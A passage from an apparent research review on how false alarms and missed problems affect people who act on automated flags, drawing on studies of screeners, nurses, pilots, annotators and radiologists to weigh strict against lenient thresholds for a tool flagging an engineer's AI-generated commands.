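In the first experiment, people whose alarms had a precision of 70% or 90% acted on almost all of them. Those at 10% precision were acting on only about 16% by the second block of trials. The group averages at 50% precision and below looked like probability matching, but most individuals didn't follow that pattern. Of the 35 people in those groups, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, three acted on nearly all of them, and the other 16 were in between.

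Ignoring the alarms was reasonable here, because people had no other evidence about the container and a miss was no worse than a false alarm. Someone who ignored every alarm at 10% precision would be right nine times out of ten and have more time for the arithmetic. In signal detection terms, these people had no sensitivity of their own, so they could only set a criterion.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared in the second experiment, where a check took about eight seconds and always gave the right answer. By the second block, only two of the 32 people whose alarms had a precision of 10% or 30% were ignoring more than half of them. These 32 people also made better decisions than people with more precise alarms. At 10% precision, 98% of responses to alarms were correct, compared with 82% at 70% precision, where people often acted without checking. The 98% somewhat overstates how well people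 did, because only one alarm in ten was true, so two errors in every hundred responses could mean missing as many as a fifth of the true alarms. Checking left less time for the arithmetic. People in the three groups with the lowest precision placed about 61 correct orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

People did only slightly fewer checks when each took 14 seconds instead of eight. Giving them a third task had a much larger effect. In the fourth experiment, people at 10% precision ignored most alarms, even though they could have checked whether each one was true. Three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. At 30% precision, people still checked most alarms.

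The second and third experiments seem encouraging for high-recall tools, but the people with the least precise alarms also had the fewest. The experimenters varied precision by changing the share of bad containers, so these people got about 42 alarms per 100 containers, compared with 72 for those with the most precise alarms. Lowering a tool's threshold reduces precision but adds flags, so the engineer's lenient queue puts her closer to the overloaded people in the fourth experiment. Each check also takes her two minutes, and she can still get it wrong.

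### Airport screeners and hidden explosives

Airport security is a closer match, because screeners have evidence of their own but it is imperfect. In some countries, software puts a red frame around anything in an X-ray image that might be explosive, and the screener decides whether the bag needs a search. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 airport screeners on a simulator with three versions of this tool. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of a Swiss research centre for airport security, gives the figures:

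| Version of the tool | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | Alarms that screeners acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to those at airports | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Stricter threshold | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The totals again look like probability matching, but they can't show it, because a perfect screener, who acted on every true alarm and no false ones, would also act on 30% of alarms when precision was 30%. We need to know which alarms people acted on. With the tool similar to those at airports, screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on bare explosives. These lack the wires and detonator that help people recognise a complete bomb, and often look like a harmless lump of organic material. The tool flagged 86% of bare explosives, so if screeners acted on half of those flags, the flags led them to detect only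 about 43%. Complete bombs were much easier to detect, and the screeners and tools together caught between 79% and 88% of them.

Screeners acted on true alarms more often than on false ones, and from this CASRA rules out that they ignored a share of the alarms at random. But a screener who dismissed a third of the alarms without looking and judged the rest carefully would also act on true alarms more often. The result fits a stricter criterion, some failures to look, or both.

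This behaviour is hard to defend as ideal, however. When three in ten flagged bags contain explosives, it is worth searching each one for a few minutes to avoid missing a bomb. But airports can't search 20% of all bags without causing long queues, so they ask screeners to dismiss false alarms. Hügli and colleagues recommend giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond whenever precision is below 50%.

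Precision at a real checkpoint would be well below 30%. Simulated explosives from tests and training appear in about 1–2% of images, and real ones are far rarer. Even counting the simulated ones, a tool with 86% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate would have a precision of about 4–8%.

A follow-up study shows that factors other than precision also affect whether people act on a flag. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, gave professional screeners a tool with 75% recall and a 9% false-alarm rate. Explosives, hidden inside laptops and other electronic devices, were in 4.2% of the images, so the tool's precision was about 27%. When the devices were scanned separately, the tool improved detection. When they stayed in the bag with everything else, screeners could see less for themselves, ignored many of the alarms and missed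 many explosives, although the tool was just as precise.

People sometimes ignore alarms for reasons that have little to do with false alarms, since they tend to give even good aids too little weight. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, found this again with an aid that was right 90% of the time, though feedback after each decision helped. So if the engineer dismisses a true flag, earlier false flags aren't necessarily the cause.

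### Hospitals and security centres

Hospital monitors and computer-security systems have much lower precision than most laboratory alarms. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) collects figures from both. Hospital studies have found that between 85% and 99.4% of alarms are invalid, which means precision is between 0.6% and 15%. Nurses in intensive care can face up to 350 alarms per bed per day.

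Bonafide and colleagues (2015) made one of the few direct measurements of hospital response times by filming nurses at work in a children's hospital. Nurses responded more slowly when they had been exposed to more alarms that needed no action in the preceding two hours, as the cry-wolf effect would predict. But the researchers did not assign nurses to hear more or fewer alarms. A nurse with many alarms may also have sicker patients and more to do, or may have just seen that the child is fine and the sensor is loose. Separating these explanations would require an experiment, such as one that changed the alarm thresholds on some wards but not the staffing or patients.

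Security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's computer networks for attacks, have a similar problem on a larger scale. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large centre where about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to true attacks, compared with one in 93 in the engineer's lenient queue. Conklin and colleagues quote a survey by the security company Vectra AI in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, couldn't act on 67% of them, and reported that 83% were false. The two estimates of precision differ widely, probably in part because an alert can be correct about suspicious behaviour that turns out not to be an attack.

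Analysts cope by writing rules that suppress whole groups of alerts and by skimming the rest, relying heavily on the severity scores their tools assign. Some of this is a reasonable change of criterion. If one kind of alert always comes from the same harmless backup program, an analyst has good reason to want more evidence before investigating the next one. But suppressing the whole group means analysts don't look at those alerts at all, and an attacker who knows about the rule can use it to avoid detection.

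The evidence that analysts' judgment gets worse is weaker than talk of "alert fatigue" suggests. Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue partly as a fall in the accuracy of analysts' decisions over a shift, but they cite mainly analysts' own perceptions and practitioner reports as evidence of that fall. Analysts may well be right about themselves, but these sources can't show how many attacks they missed or whether false alarms were the cause.

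Too many alerts would be a problem even if analysts trusted every one. A team that has time for a third of its alerts will leave the rest unread, whatever their precision. When misses are serious, the engineer's lenient setting loses its advantage once about 43% of alerts get no action. The teams in the Vectra survey left a larger share than that without action, although they presumably tried to skip the least important ones.

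### Where false alarms did little harm

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, found no cry-wolf effect among working air traffic controllers. The controllers' alerting system warns them when two aircraft are on course to pass too close. Nearly half of the 495 alerts in the study were false. Control centres with more false alerts also had more alerts without a response, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers there ignored true alerts or responded more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared.

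The last finding probably explains much of the rest. Controllers watch the aircraft continuously, so they are usually already following the situation that triggers an alert. They may reasonably do nothing about a false alert because they know the aircraft will pass safely. The engineer lacks this context because she first sees a command when the tool flags it. The controllers' alerts were also true more than half of the time, so the study is weak evidence about what happens at a precision of 1%.

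Driving studies have mixed results on whether false alarms weaken drivers' responses to warnings. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, cite simulator experiments by Maltz and Shinar (2004) and by Schwarz and Fastenmeier (2017) in which drivers complied with collision warnings at similar rates despite different false-alarm rates. In other simulator experiments, warnings made drivers brake sooner even when the false-alarm rate was above 20%. However, other studies found that false alarms reduced compliance.

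Song and Wolfe's own results were less favourable to imperfect warnings. In their first experiment, 46 drivers watched short dashcam clips, each with a hazard, and reported which side of the road it was on. In the warning block, a beep played in four-fifths of the clips and made drivers faster, by up to about 400 milliseconds when it came early. In the second experiment, only half of the clips had a hazard, and some beeps were false. The beeps were right 80% of the time for one group of drivers and 50% of the time for another. Neither group detected hazards any faster or more accurately with the beep than without it. They evidently heard it, because they were quicker to report that there was no hazard after a false beep.

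This doesn't prove that false alarms removed the benefit, because hazards also became less common in the second experiment. The drivers were also already very accurate, so the beep had little to add. But these drivers, who could see the road for themselves, got nothing from a beep with 80% precision, while people at the chemical plant, who had no other evidence, acted on nearly every alarm at 70% precision.

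Song and Wolfe suggest that people may tolerate only a certain number of false alarms in a session. The simulator studies with stable compliance had eight or fewer, and theirs had at least 20. If only a fixed number mattered, high precision would help the engineer little, because at two minutes per flag she would reach her twentieth false flag after about 40 minutes in the lenient queue and about an hour in the strict one. It seems more likely that people also notice how many true alarms come between the false ones, as the experiments on precision imply.

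People can also comply too much. In Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, participants partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to invalid ones throughout the experiment. They found these hardest to ignore when the display combined them with the information they had to judge. A large red mark across the engineer's command might influence her in the same way, even after she has learned that most such marks are wrong. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, Wickens and Colcombe found that a cockpit alert with four false alarms for every miss improved accuracy and performance on other tasks.

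### False alarms that make sense

The driving studies may also disagree because people don't treat all false alarms alike. Researchers call an alarm false if the driver can see no reason for it, and unnecessary if there was a plausible danger that didn't materialise, such as a pedestrian who steps towards the road and then stops. According to Song and Wolfe, several studies found that unnecessary alarms reduce compliance less than false ones and leave drivers with a better opinion of the system. In a simulator with continuous traffic, drivers may have found reasons for warnings that would seem baseless in a two-second clip.

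The engineer's false flags probably include both kinds. If the tool flags the deletion of a large directory that turns out to hold old test files, she can see why, and may be glad she looked. If it flags a command that only prints the date, she learns that the tool reacts to things that don't matter. Two queues with the same precision could therefore affect her differently, depending on how many of their false flags seem unreasonable.

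Even understandable false alarms can become easy to dismiss once they are familiar. Analysts in security centres learn to ignore a kind of alert because they know the harmless behaviour behind it. After fifty flags on directory deletions, all for old test files, the engineer may still trust the tool in general but barely glance at the fifty-first.

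## Are missed problems or false alarms worse for the person using an alarm?

A stricter threshold would spare the engineer from reviewing most of those directory deletions, but the tool would then miss more of the dangerous commands. Someone who knows that an alarm often misses problems will keep checking for them herself, which takes attention away from her other tasks.

Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance suggests a simple model in which false alarms reduce only a reviewer's compliance with flags, and misses reduce only the reviewer's reliance on the absence of a flag. An ideal reviewer would behave this way.

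### Do false alarms and misses have separate effects?

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested the model on 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting ball in place while they watched a gauge. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. Students had to work out its value and press a key if it was outside a permitted range, which changed every 30 seconds. The value went out of range, which the study called a "system failure", in half of the 80 trials. One group had no help, and another had a spoken alarm that was always right. The other two groups had alarms that were right in 60% of trials, and these students knew which kind of error to expect.

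| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged, of 40 | none | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms in 40 trials without a failure | none | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Students' d′ | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |

Misses had the effect the model predicts. Students with the miss-prone alarm responded to its rare alerts in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect alarm, but they controlled the ball less well because they kept looking at the gauge.

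False alarms did more damage than the model predicts. Students in the false-alarm group took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, and they also controlled the ball badly while the alarm was silent. Their alarm never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until it sounded. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone group and roughly 100 to 130 for the other two groups. The difference between 243 and 182 could be due to chance.

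Dixon and colleagues suggest several reasons why false alarms might lower reliance. An alarm that sounds in 72 of 80 trials interrupts people far more than one that sounds in eight. People also notice a false alarm more easily than a miss, and may decide that the whole system is bad. They may also look at the gauge in advance to judge the next alarm more quickly, though they actually judged it more slowly.

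The researchers conclude that false alarms are worse than misses. But their figures for how often students agreed with each alarm imply that both groups detected nearly all the failures. Students with the false-alarm-prone alarm reported about 93% of them. Students with the miss-prone alarm reported about 96%, including all eight that it flagged and 95% of the 32 that it missed. The groups differed more in how often they wrongly reported a failure, which the first group did in about 30% of the trials that had none and the second in 18%. In the engineer's job, more wrong reports would mean blocking more harmless commands.

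The miss-prone group also had an advantage that the engineer lacks. The gauge was always on the screen, so students could find the failures that the alarm missed. If they had seen the gauge only after an alarm, the miss-prone group could have caught at most eight of the 40 failures, while the false-alarm-prone group would probably still have caught about 37.

Wiczorek and colleagues found the same asymmetry with less extreme aids in an experiment where students searched blurred images for the digit 3. When 95% of the red "target" cues were right, students relied on the green "no target" cues. When only 75% of the red cues were right, students showed no measurable reliance on the green ones, although 90% of the green cues were right in both cases. Changing the accuracy of the green cues from 75% to 95% had no significant effect on compliance with the red ones, but each group had only 15 people,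 so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

This result is hard to explain by false alarms being easier to notice, because green cues were as visible as red ones and students learned after every trial whether they had been right. The researchers suggest that people may fear overlooking something more than they fear a false alarm, so they fall back on checking whenever they lose trust in an aid. But the aid with less accurate red cues was also worse overall, since both aids had a recall of about 90% but its false-alarm rate was about 31%, compared with about 5% for the other. The experiment therefore compared a poor tool with a good one, not two thresholds on the same tool.

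Other results fit the simple model better. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, gave 68 people a collision-avoidance aid for simulated drones and made its misses as noticeable as its false alarms. Compliance was higher with the miss-prone aid, and reliance was higher with the false-alarm-prone one. Both kinds of error reduced trust by a similar amount. In Schuler's (2024) experiment, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, 125 people adjusted their responses to alarms and to silence separately, according to how often each was right.

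False alarms fairly clearly lower compliance, but researchers disagree about whether they also lower reliance. If they do, that isn't always bad. Checking the gauge was a waste of the students' attention because the alarm never missed a problem. An engineer who had lost some faith in her tool might spot-check a few unflagged commands and occasionally find a bad one.

### A more sensitive alarm in the cockpit

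The experiments by Wickens and Colcombe are some of the best evidence for a low threshold. Student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a box, a task meant to resemble flying, while they watched a small traffic display in the corner of the screen. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and the pilots had to click on any that would pass within three miles of their own. An imperfect alert helped them find these conflicts.

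Twelve pilots worked with an alert that made as many false alarms as misses. In a second experiment, twelve others with similar flying experience used an alert that made four false alarms for every miss. The researchers told the pilots to give slightly more weight to the cursor than to the traffic.

| | Equal numbers of errors | Four false alarms per miss |
|---|---|---|
| Alert's recall | 78% | 91% |
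| Alert's false-alarm rate | 29% | 47% |
| Alert's precision | 78% | about 70% |
| Alert's d′ | 1.33 | 1.54 |
| Pilots' d′ | 1.89 | 3.38 |
| Pilots' tracking error | 273.7 | 244.7 |

The pilots with the more sensitive alert were far better at telling conflicts from safe passes, and their tracking error was about 11% lower. They took around nine seconds to respond in both experiments, with no significant difference overall. But when the cursor was easy to control, pilots with more false alarms responded more slowly, which looks like a mild cry-wolf effect. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that designers have good reason to prefer false alarms to misses, at least at moderate settings.

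The lower tracking error makes sense if pilots trusted the more sensitive alert to warn them of conflicts and spent less time watching the traffic themselves. But the paper is inconsistent about reliance, which rose with the two-level alert according to the results section and fell according to the discussion.

The rise in the pilots' d′ is harder to explain, because the alert had hardly improved. The researchers suggest that slower responses gave the aircraft time to come closer, which made conflicts easier to judge, but they admit that much of the improvement remains unexplained. The engineer wouldn't benefit from such a delay, because a command looks the same after a minute as it did at first. The two small groups of pilots may also have differed in ability, or something else may have changed between the experiments.

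In some sessions, pilots used a three-level alert, which added an amber light or the spoken words "traffic traffic" for aircraft that would pass about three or four miles away. The extra level gave no general benefit, even though it could have let pilots finish what they were doing before they dealt with a "maybe". In the experiment with equal errors, tracking was slightly worse with three levels than with two, and responses were faster when the cursor was easy to control but slower when it was hard. In the other experiment, the extra level made pilots less accurate when the cursor was hard to control. This was perhaps partly because the "maybe" alert appeared for the aircraft that were hardest to judge, so it added little to what pilots could already see.

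About half of the aircraft in both experiments were on course for a conflict, far more than in any real airspace. This is why an alert that flagged 47% of the safe aircraft could still be right about 70% of the time. If one output in a thousand were bad, as at the software company, a tool with the same recall and false-alarm rate would be right about once in every 500 flags. Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying their conclusion to very low thresholds, where the cry-wolf effect might be much larger.

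### Complacency about unflagged items

Relying heavily on an alarm frees attention for other work, but it leaves people less able to catch the problems the alarm misses. Psychologists call this complacency. According to Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, definitions of complacency generally involve checking an automated system less often than one should and missing errors as a result. Complacency affects experts as well as novices and is more likely when the system is very reliable.

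Merritt and colleagues add that complacency may occur mainly when the system competes with other tasks for a person's attention. In one study they review, people with several tasks became more complacent as the automation grew more reliable, but people with nothing else to do did not. Eye-tracking studies found that people who missed the automation's errors had looked less at the part of the screen that would have revealed them. Moving that part to the centre of the screen didn't solve the problem, so people must have been neglecting the information even when it was in front of them.

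Some of this neglect is rational, because checking takes time and is rarely useful when things are nearly always fine. Schuler pooled results from 22 studies in which people did another task alongside the one with the alarm. People checked an alarm's silences less often when more of them were correct. Checking fell by roughly nine percentage points for every ten-point rise in the share of correct silences, though that estimate comes from only two studies.

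People can also lose faith in an alarm's silence when it becomes only slightly less reliable. Schuler describes a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey in a simulated chemical plant. Compliance fell by about a quarter when precision dropped from 90% to 70%. Reliance fell by a similar amount when the share of correct silences dropped only from 98% to 93%. This could be good news for high-precision tools, since people might notice the extra misses and start searching for problems themselves.

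The software company's tool misses too few bad commands for that. If the engineer read unflagged commands at random for two minutes each, she would find a bad one about every 60 hours with the strict tool and every 600 hours with the lenient one. Either way, she would learn from experience that unflagged commands are safe, and would likely become complacent. Complacency does more harm under the strict setting, which leaves 54 bad commands unflagged instead of five. A high-precision tool needs somebody to keep searching the unflagged outputs, but that person will rarely find a bad one to encourage them to continue.

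Medicine has similar problems. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a review of AI in healthcare, reports that clinicians are most inclined to accept a machine's advice without looking further when it labels a case as normal. People can also neglect the unflagged parts of a flagged item. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people looked for cancerous masses in medical images after software had marked suspicious areas. They missed far fewer masses when the mark was in the right place, but relied on the marks too heavily. If the engineer's tool highlighted one line of a long script, she might read that line carefully and overlook a more dangerous one further down.

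### Can an unreliable alarm be worse than none?

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon argued in a 2007 review that an alarm can do more harm than good if it is right less than about 70% of the time. *Separation Management*, a 2012 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, explains how Wickens and Dixon reached this figure. They took 35 comparisons between people with and without an imperfect aid, and scored each one mainly as 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it, and 0 otherwise. They plotted these scores against how often the aid was right. The best-fitting line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

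The figure has been influential, and *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* still cites it as a critical threshold, but it rests on thin evidence. Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis using effect sizes, a better measure, from 34 comparisons in 12 studies. Their line crossed zero at 65%, with a confidence interval from 39% to 72%. All the comparisons in which an aid did harm came from two studies by one research group, one of which was the experiment with the hard-to-read gauge. Without those two studies, the line would not have crossed zero.

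Later experiments don't point to a single threshold either. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found that aids with 85% or 96% reliability improved people's performance, while one with 60% reliability did not. But in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, people were more accurate without an aid than with one that was right 85% of the time. That task was fairly easy, so people needed little help. Wiczorek and Meyer explain that people should follow an aid only when it separates good cases from bad ones better than they can. How reliable an aid must be to be worthwhile therefore depends on the user and the task.

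Even if the 70% rule were correct, it wouldn't help the software company choose a threshold. If we count every output, its tool is right 91% of the time at the lenient setting and 99.8% at the strict one. If we count only flags, it is right 1% of the time at the lenient setting and 32% at the strict one. So both settings pass the 70% test when we count every output, and both fail when we count only flags.

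Rein and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they assessed software that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. The software did better than their estimated threshold when they counted many correct silences, and worse when they counted none. They also found no reliable relationship between an aid's precision and its benefit. In one of their studies, people whose only task was a visual search performed much better with an aid whose alerts were right just 23% of the time.

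### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from which alarms the experimenters compared. Dixon and colleagues compared an alarm that was wrong in nearly half of its alerts with one that never raised a false alarm. Wickens and Colcombe's two alerts differed much less. The more sensitive one missed 9% of conflicts instead of 22%, while its precision was about 70% instead of 78%. It added so few false alarms for each extra conflict it found that it is not surprising pilots did better with it. The software company faces a worse trade-off, because moving from the strict setting to the lenient one raises recall from 46% to 95% but lowers precision from 32% to 1%.

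The number of errors that people experience matters too. In an earlier study by Dixon and Wickens, pilots flew a simulated drone, and their alarm made only a handful of errors. The gauges had green and red zones, so checking them took little effort. Schuler counts this study as support for separate effects, whereas Dixon and colleagues see a hint in it that false alarms damage both compliance and reliance. The experiment was too small to confirm this. They used the harder gauge and many more errors in their later study partly to settle the question.

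Researchers also measure compliance in different ways. Some count how often people agree with an alarm. Schuler warns that this can mislead when people can see for themselves whether there is a problem, because they will agree more often with a more accurate alarm even if they ignore it. Other researchers use response times, but people can have good reasons to respond slowly.

Finally, the harm done by a poor response to an alarm depends on what else the person is doing. Much of the evidence against false alarms in the gauge experiment, and for them in the cockpit, came from tracking error. An engineer who only reviews flags has no tracking task to neglect, though interruptions may hurt one who also writes code. Real problems were also far more frequent in the experiments with the gauge, the blurred images and the aircraft. They made up about half of all cases, so people met one every minute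 or so, whereas the engineer with the lenient queue would read for about three hours between bad commands.

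## Which setting did better when AI assistants were compared directly?

In the largest study comparing high-recall and high-precision AI assistants, professionals were faster and missed less with the high-recall one. The other studies found smaller or less certain differences. In most of these studies, real targets were hundreds of times more common than bad outputs are at the software company.

### Finding faces in video

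A company may have to blur every face in a video before sharing it if the people shown haven't agreed to appear. A face missed in a single frame can identify someone throughout the video, so recall matters more than precision. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023) had 78 professional data annotators draw boxes around the faces in 30-second clips. The annotators spent 3,466 hours on this and earned their usual hourly rate, so they had no reason to rush.

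One group of 26 worked without AI. Two other groups, each also of 26, corrected boxes that an AI had already drawn around faces in the clips. The high-precision AI kept only faces detected with a confidence of at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The high-recall AI used the same detector but kept almost everything, down to a confidence of 0.01.

The researchers judged the annotators mainly on speed and recall. They also reported the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high.

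| | No AI | High-precision AI | High-recall AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score of the AI alone | none | 93.4% | 90.9% |
| F1 score after the annotators' work | 94.5% | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| Average time per clip | 1.05 hours | 0.91 hours | 0.73 hours |

People with the high-recall AI took 20% less time than people with the high-precision AI, even though their AI's initial boxes were worse. Their recall was also significantly higher. The two groups ended with almost the same F1 score, so the high-recall group must have had slightly lower precision, which means it left more false boxes in place. That is a good trade when the aim is to hide faces, because blurring an object by mistake harms nobody.

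When a clip showed about one face at a time, the three groups took a similar amount of time. When it showed two or more, the high-recall group was faster than both other groups. The high-recall AI sped up both novices and veterans, while the high-precision AI sped up only veterans.

### Why extra false boxes saved time

An annotator can delete a false box from the whole clip with two clicks, because the AI links the boxes that follow the same object from frame to frame. Adding a missing face takes much longer, because the annotator has to notice the face, draw a box and adjust it as the face moves. This could in principle take a click for each of the clip's 900 frames, but in practice it takes fewer because the software fills in the frames between two hand-drawn boxes.

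A lower threshold saves time as long as it doesn't add too many false boxes for each extra face it finds. If drawing a box around a missed face took 40 clicks, an annotator would still save time with up to 19 extra false boxes to delete for each extra face found.

Xu and colleagues also removed the false boxes that caused the most trouble. Screen recordings from two pilot sessions had shown that annotators spent most of their effort on a small share of the AI's suggestions. These were tiny boxes, clusters of duplicates, and boxes that appeared for only a few frames. The high-recall AI therefore kept one box from each cluster and dropped any that lasted fewer than ten frames, which also removed some real faces. The high-precision AI used an existing tracking program designed to run without human review. The two AIs therefore differed in more than their thresholds, and some of the time saved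 may have come from the clean-up.

The time saving would not carry over to the software company. The annotators had to look at every frame, with or without boxes, so a high-recall AI saved them much of the work of finding missed faces and drawing boxes around them. The engineer never looks at unflagged commands, so a lower threshold saves her no time. Moving from the strict setting to the lenient one adds nearly 180 false flags, or about six hours of reading, for each extra bad command flagged. In return, she gets a chance to catch bad commands she would otherwise never see. An annotator could still find a face that the high-precision AI had missed, so high recall is even more valuable to the engineer, provided she keeps reading carefully.

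The video study can't show which setting would suit the engineer, because nobody in it worked with a tool that was usually wrong. The high-recall AI had an F1 score of 90.9%, which means that at least 83% of its boxes were right, even if it found every face. Its users therefore had to reject at most about one box in six, so there was little opportunity for a cry-wolf effect. The engineer's lenient queue has 92 false flags for every true one.

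### After the AI was withdrawn

After two or three weeks, all three groups annotated another 12 clips without AI. People who had used the high-recall AI were as fast as those who had never used AI, but people who had used the high-precision AI were slower than both, mainly because their novices were slower on clips with many faces. The high-precision group also had lower recall than the high-recall group, mostly because of the veterans.

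This is surprising because correcting the high-precision AI had given them more practice at adding missing faces, which is most of the work without AI. Xu and colleagues suggest that people had adopted the AI's boxes as a standard. After weeks of seeing clips with faces left unmarked, they may have come to regard such clips as acceptable. A strict flagging tool could similarly lead the engineer to think that only blatant cases count as bad.

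The evidence for this harm is weaker than the evidence for the time saved. The researchers matched the groups on experience, but not on earlier speed or recall, so the groups may have differed from the start. The difference in recall was between the two AI groups, so it doesn't show that the high-precision group became worse than people who never used AI. The two AIs also used different tracking programs, and the researchers partly blame the high-precision AI's program for the slower work.

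Some former users of the high-recall AI were harmed too. Once the AI was removed, both AI groups included more people with unusually low recall than the group that had never used it. On the hardest clips, this was clearest among former users of the high-recall AI. The researchers think both AIs had helped weaker annotators perform better than they would have on their own.

### Which errors people accept

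*Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) compared two versions of an email assistant that highlights meeting requests and offers to add them to the user's calendar. Each version classified 10 of 20 emails correctly. The high-recall version wrongly highlighted eight emails and missed two requests, while the high-precision version wrongly highlighted two and missed eight.

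The 325 people in the analysis preferred the high-recall version. The researchers had expected the opposite, in line with a common belief among practitioners. Participants rated the high-recall version as about 13 percentage points more accurate, although the two were equally accurate, and were more willing to use it. The researchers' explanation resembles the one for the face boxes. A user can ignore a false highlight at a glance, but has to find a missed request by reading the email and then enter the meeting by hand.

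The comparison wasn't entirely fair, however. Seven of the 20 emails contained meeting requests in the high-recall version, compared with 13 in the high-precision version, so people with the high-precision version had almost twice as many meetings to arrange. They may have blamed the assistant for the extra work.

People also don't reliably prefer the tool that helps them most. In the video study, annotators who had worked both with and without AI preferred the manual method in several respects, although the AI groups had been faster and more accurate than the group without AI. So if the engineer complained about the lenient queue, that wouldn't prove she was catching less.

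### Mines in sonar images

Navies usually set mine-detection software to flag anything suspicious, because a missed mine can sink a ship. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested this choice on 70 people new to the task. Half of the sonar images contained a mine, and the software drew a rectangle around anything it classified as one.

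The software had a d′ of 2 and was right about 83% of the images at both settings. The stricter setting flagged 78% of the mines, with a false-alarm rate of 12%. The more lenient setting flagged 90%, with a false-alarm rate of 24%. Everyone used both settings, but only half the participants learned which one was in use and how often to expect false alarms.

The setting made no significant difference to response times or to how well people could tell mines from other objects (d′). They judged 81% of the images correctly with the strict setting and 82% with the lenient one. In a later block without the software, after some practice, they judged 84% correctly. Their d′ was significantly lower with the lenient setting than in that unaided block, so Knocton and colleagues advise caution with high false-alarm rates. But the direct comparison gives no clear reason to prefer the strict setting.

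False alarms didn't produce a cry-wolf effect, which would have made people more reluctant to report mines. Among people who didn't know the setting, the average criterion fell from 1.12 with the strict setting to 1.01 with the lenient one, meaning they became slightly more willing to report a mine. The criterion of people who knew the setting hardly changed. One likely reason is that nobody received feedback during these blocks, and people can't learn to distrust the tool from false alarms they don't recognise. Even at the lenient setting, 79% of the tool's flags were correct, so there were also few false alarms to learn from.

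All of these criteria are high for a task in which half the images contain a mine. Together with the accuracy figures, they imply that the novices reported only about two-thirds of the mines, although the lenient tool had flagged 90%. The novices seem to have rejected many correct flags even though the tool was usually right.

### Older marks on mammograms

Breast screening adopted software with many false alarms long before current AI. Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist to inspect. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* tested a CAD system that placed an average of 2.8 marks on each case. Nineteen radiologists read 120 cases with and without the marks. In 31 cases, the woman was later diagnosed with a cancer that the original screening hadn't found.

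With the marks, radiologists caught 42.1% of the cancers instead of 32.2%, but they also recalled 23.9% of the women without cancer for further tests, up from 16.9%. They made about two extra false recalls for each extra cancer caught, in a test where a quarter of the women had cancer. If the same rates applied at a more realistic prevalence of 0.6%, there would be more than 100 extra false recalls for each extra cancer caught. *The optimal use of computer aided detection* reports that CAD brought little benefit in actual clinical use, despite costing an estimated $400 million a year.

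Missing marks also caused problems. In a study of 341 mammograms described by Patient Care Online, radiologists were less likely to follow up a visible lesion that CAD had left unmarked than when they worked without CAD. So they relied on the absence of a mark even though they could see the whole image.

Zheng and colleagues (2001), in *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments*, varied recall and the number of false marks separately. Seven radiologists read mammograms with marks on either 90% or 50% of the suspicious features and an average of either 0.5 or two false marks per image. They did best with high recall and few false marks. False marks did more harm when the radiologists were looking for masses, and unmarked features did more harm when they were looking for clusters of tiny calcium deposits. Less accurate marks also led them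 to miss more in the unmarked areas. But this experiment compared better tools with worse ones, rather than two thresholds of the same tool.

Newer AI tools seem to have a better trade-off. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), general radiologists who adopted an AI-based workflow found 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 3.76 before, while their recall rate rose from 9.06% to 10.4%. That is roughly 11 extra recalls for each extra cancer found. The difference from the CAD test is large, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because the CAD test used unusually difficult cancers.

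### One X-ray tool at two thresholds

The closest medical test of the software company's choice comes from *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* (Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues, 2026). Six radiologists used the same AI at two thresholds to read chest X-rays from 375 patients, in sessions a month apart. They didn't know which threshold they had. In each session they read the X-rays first without the AI and then again with it.

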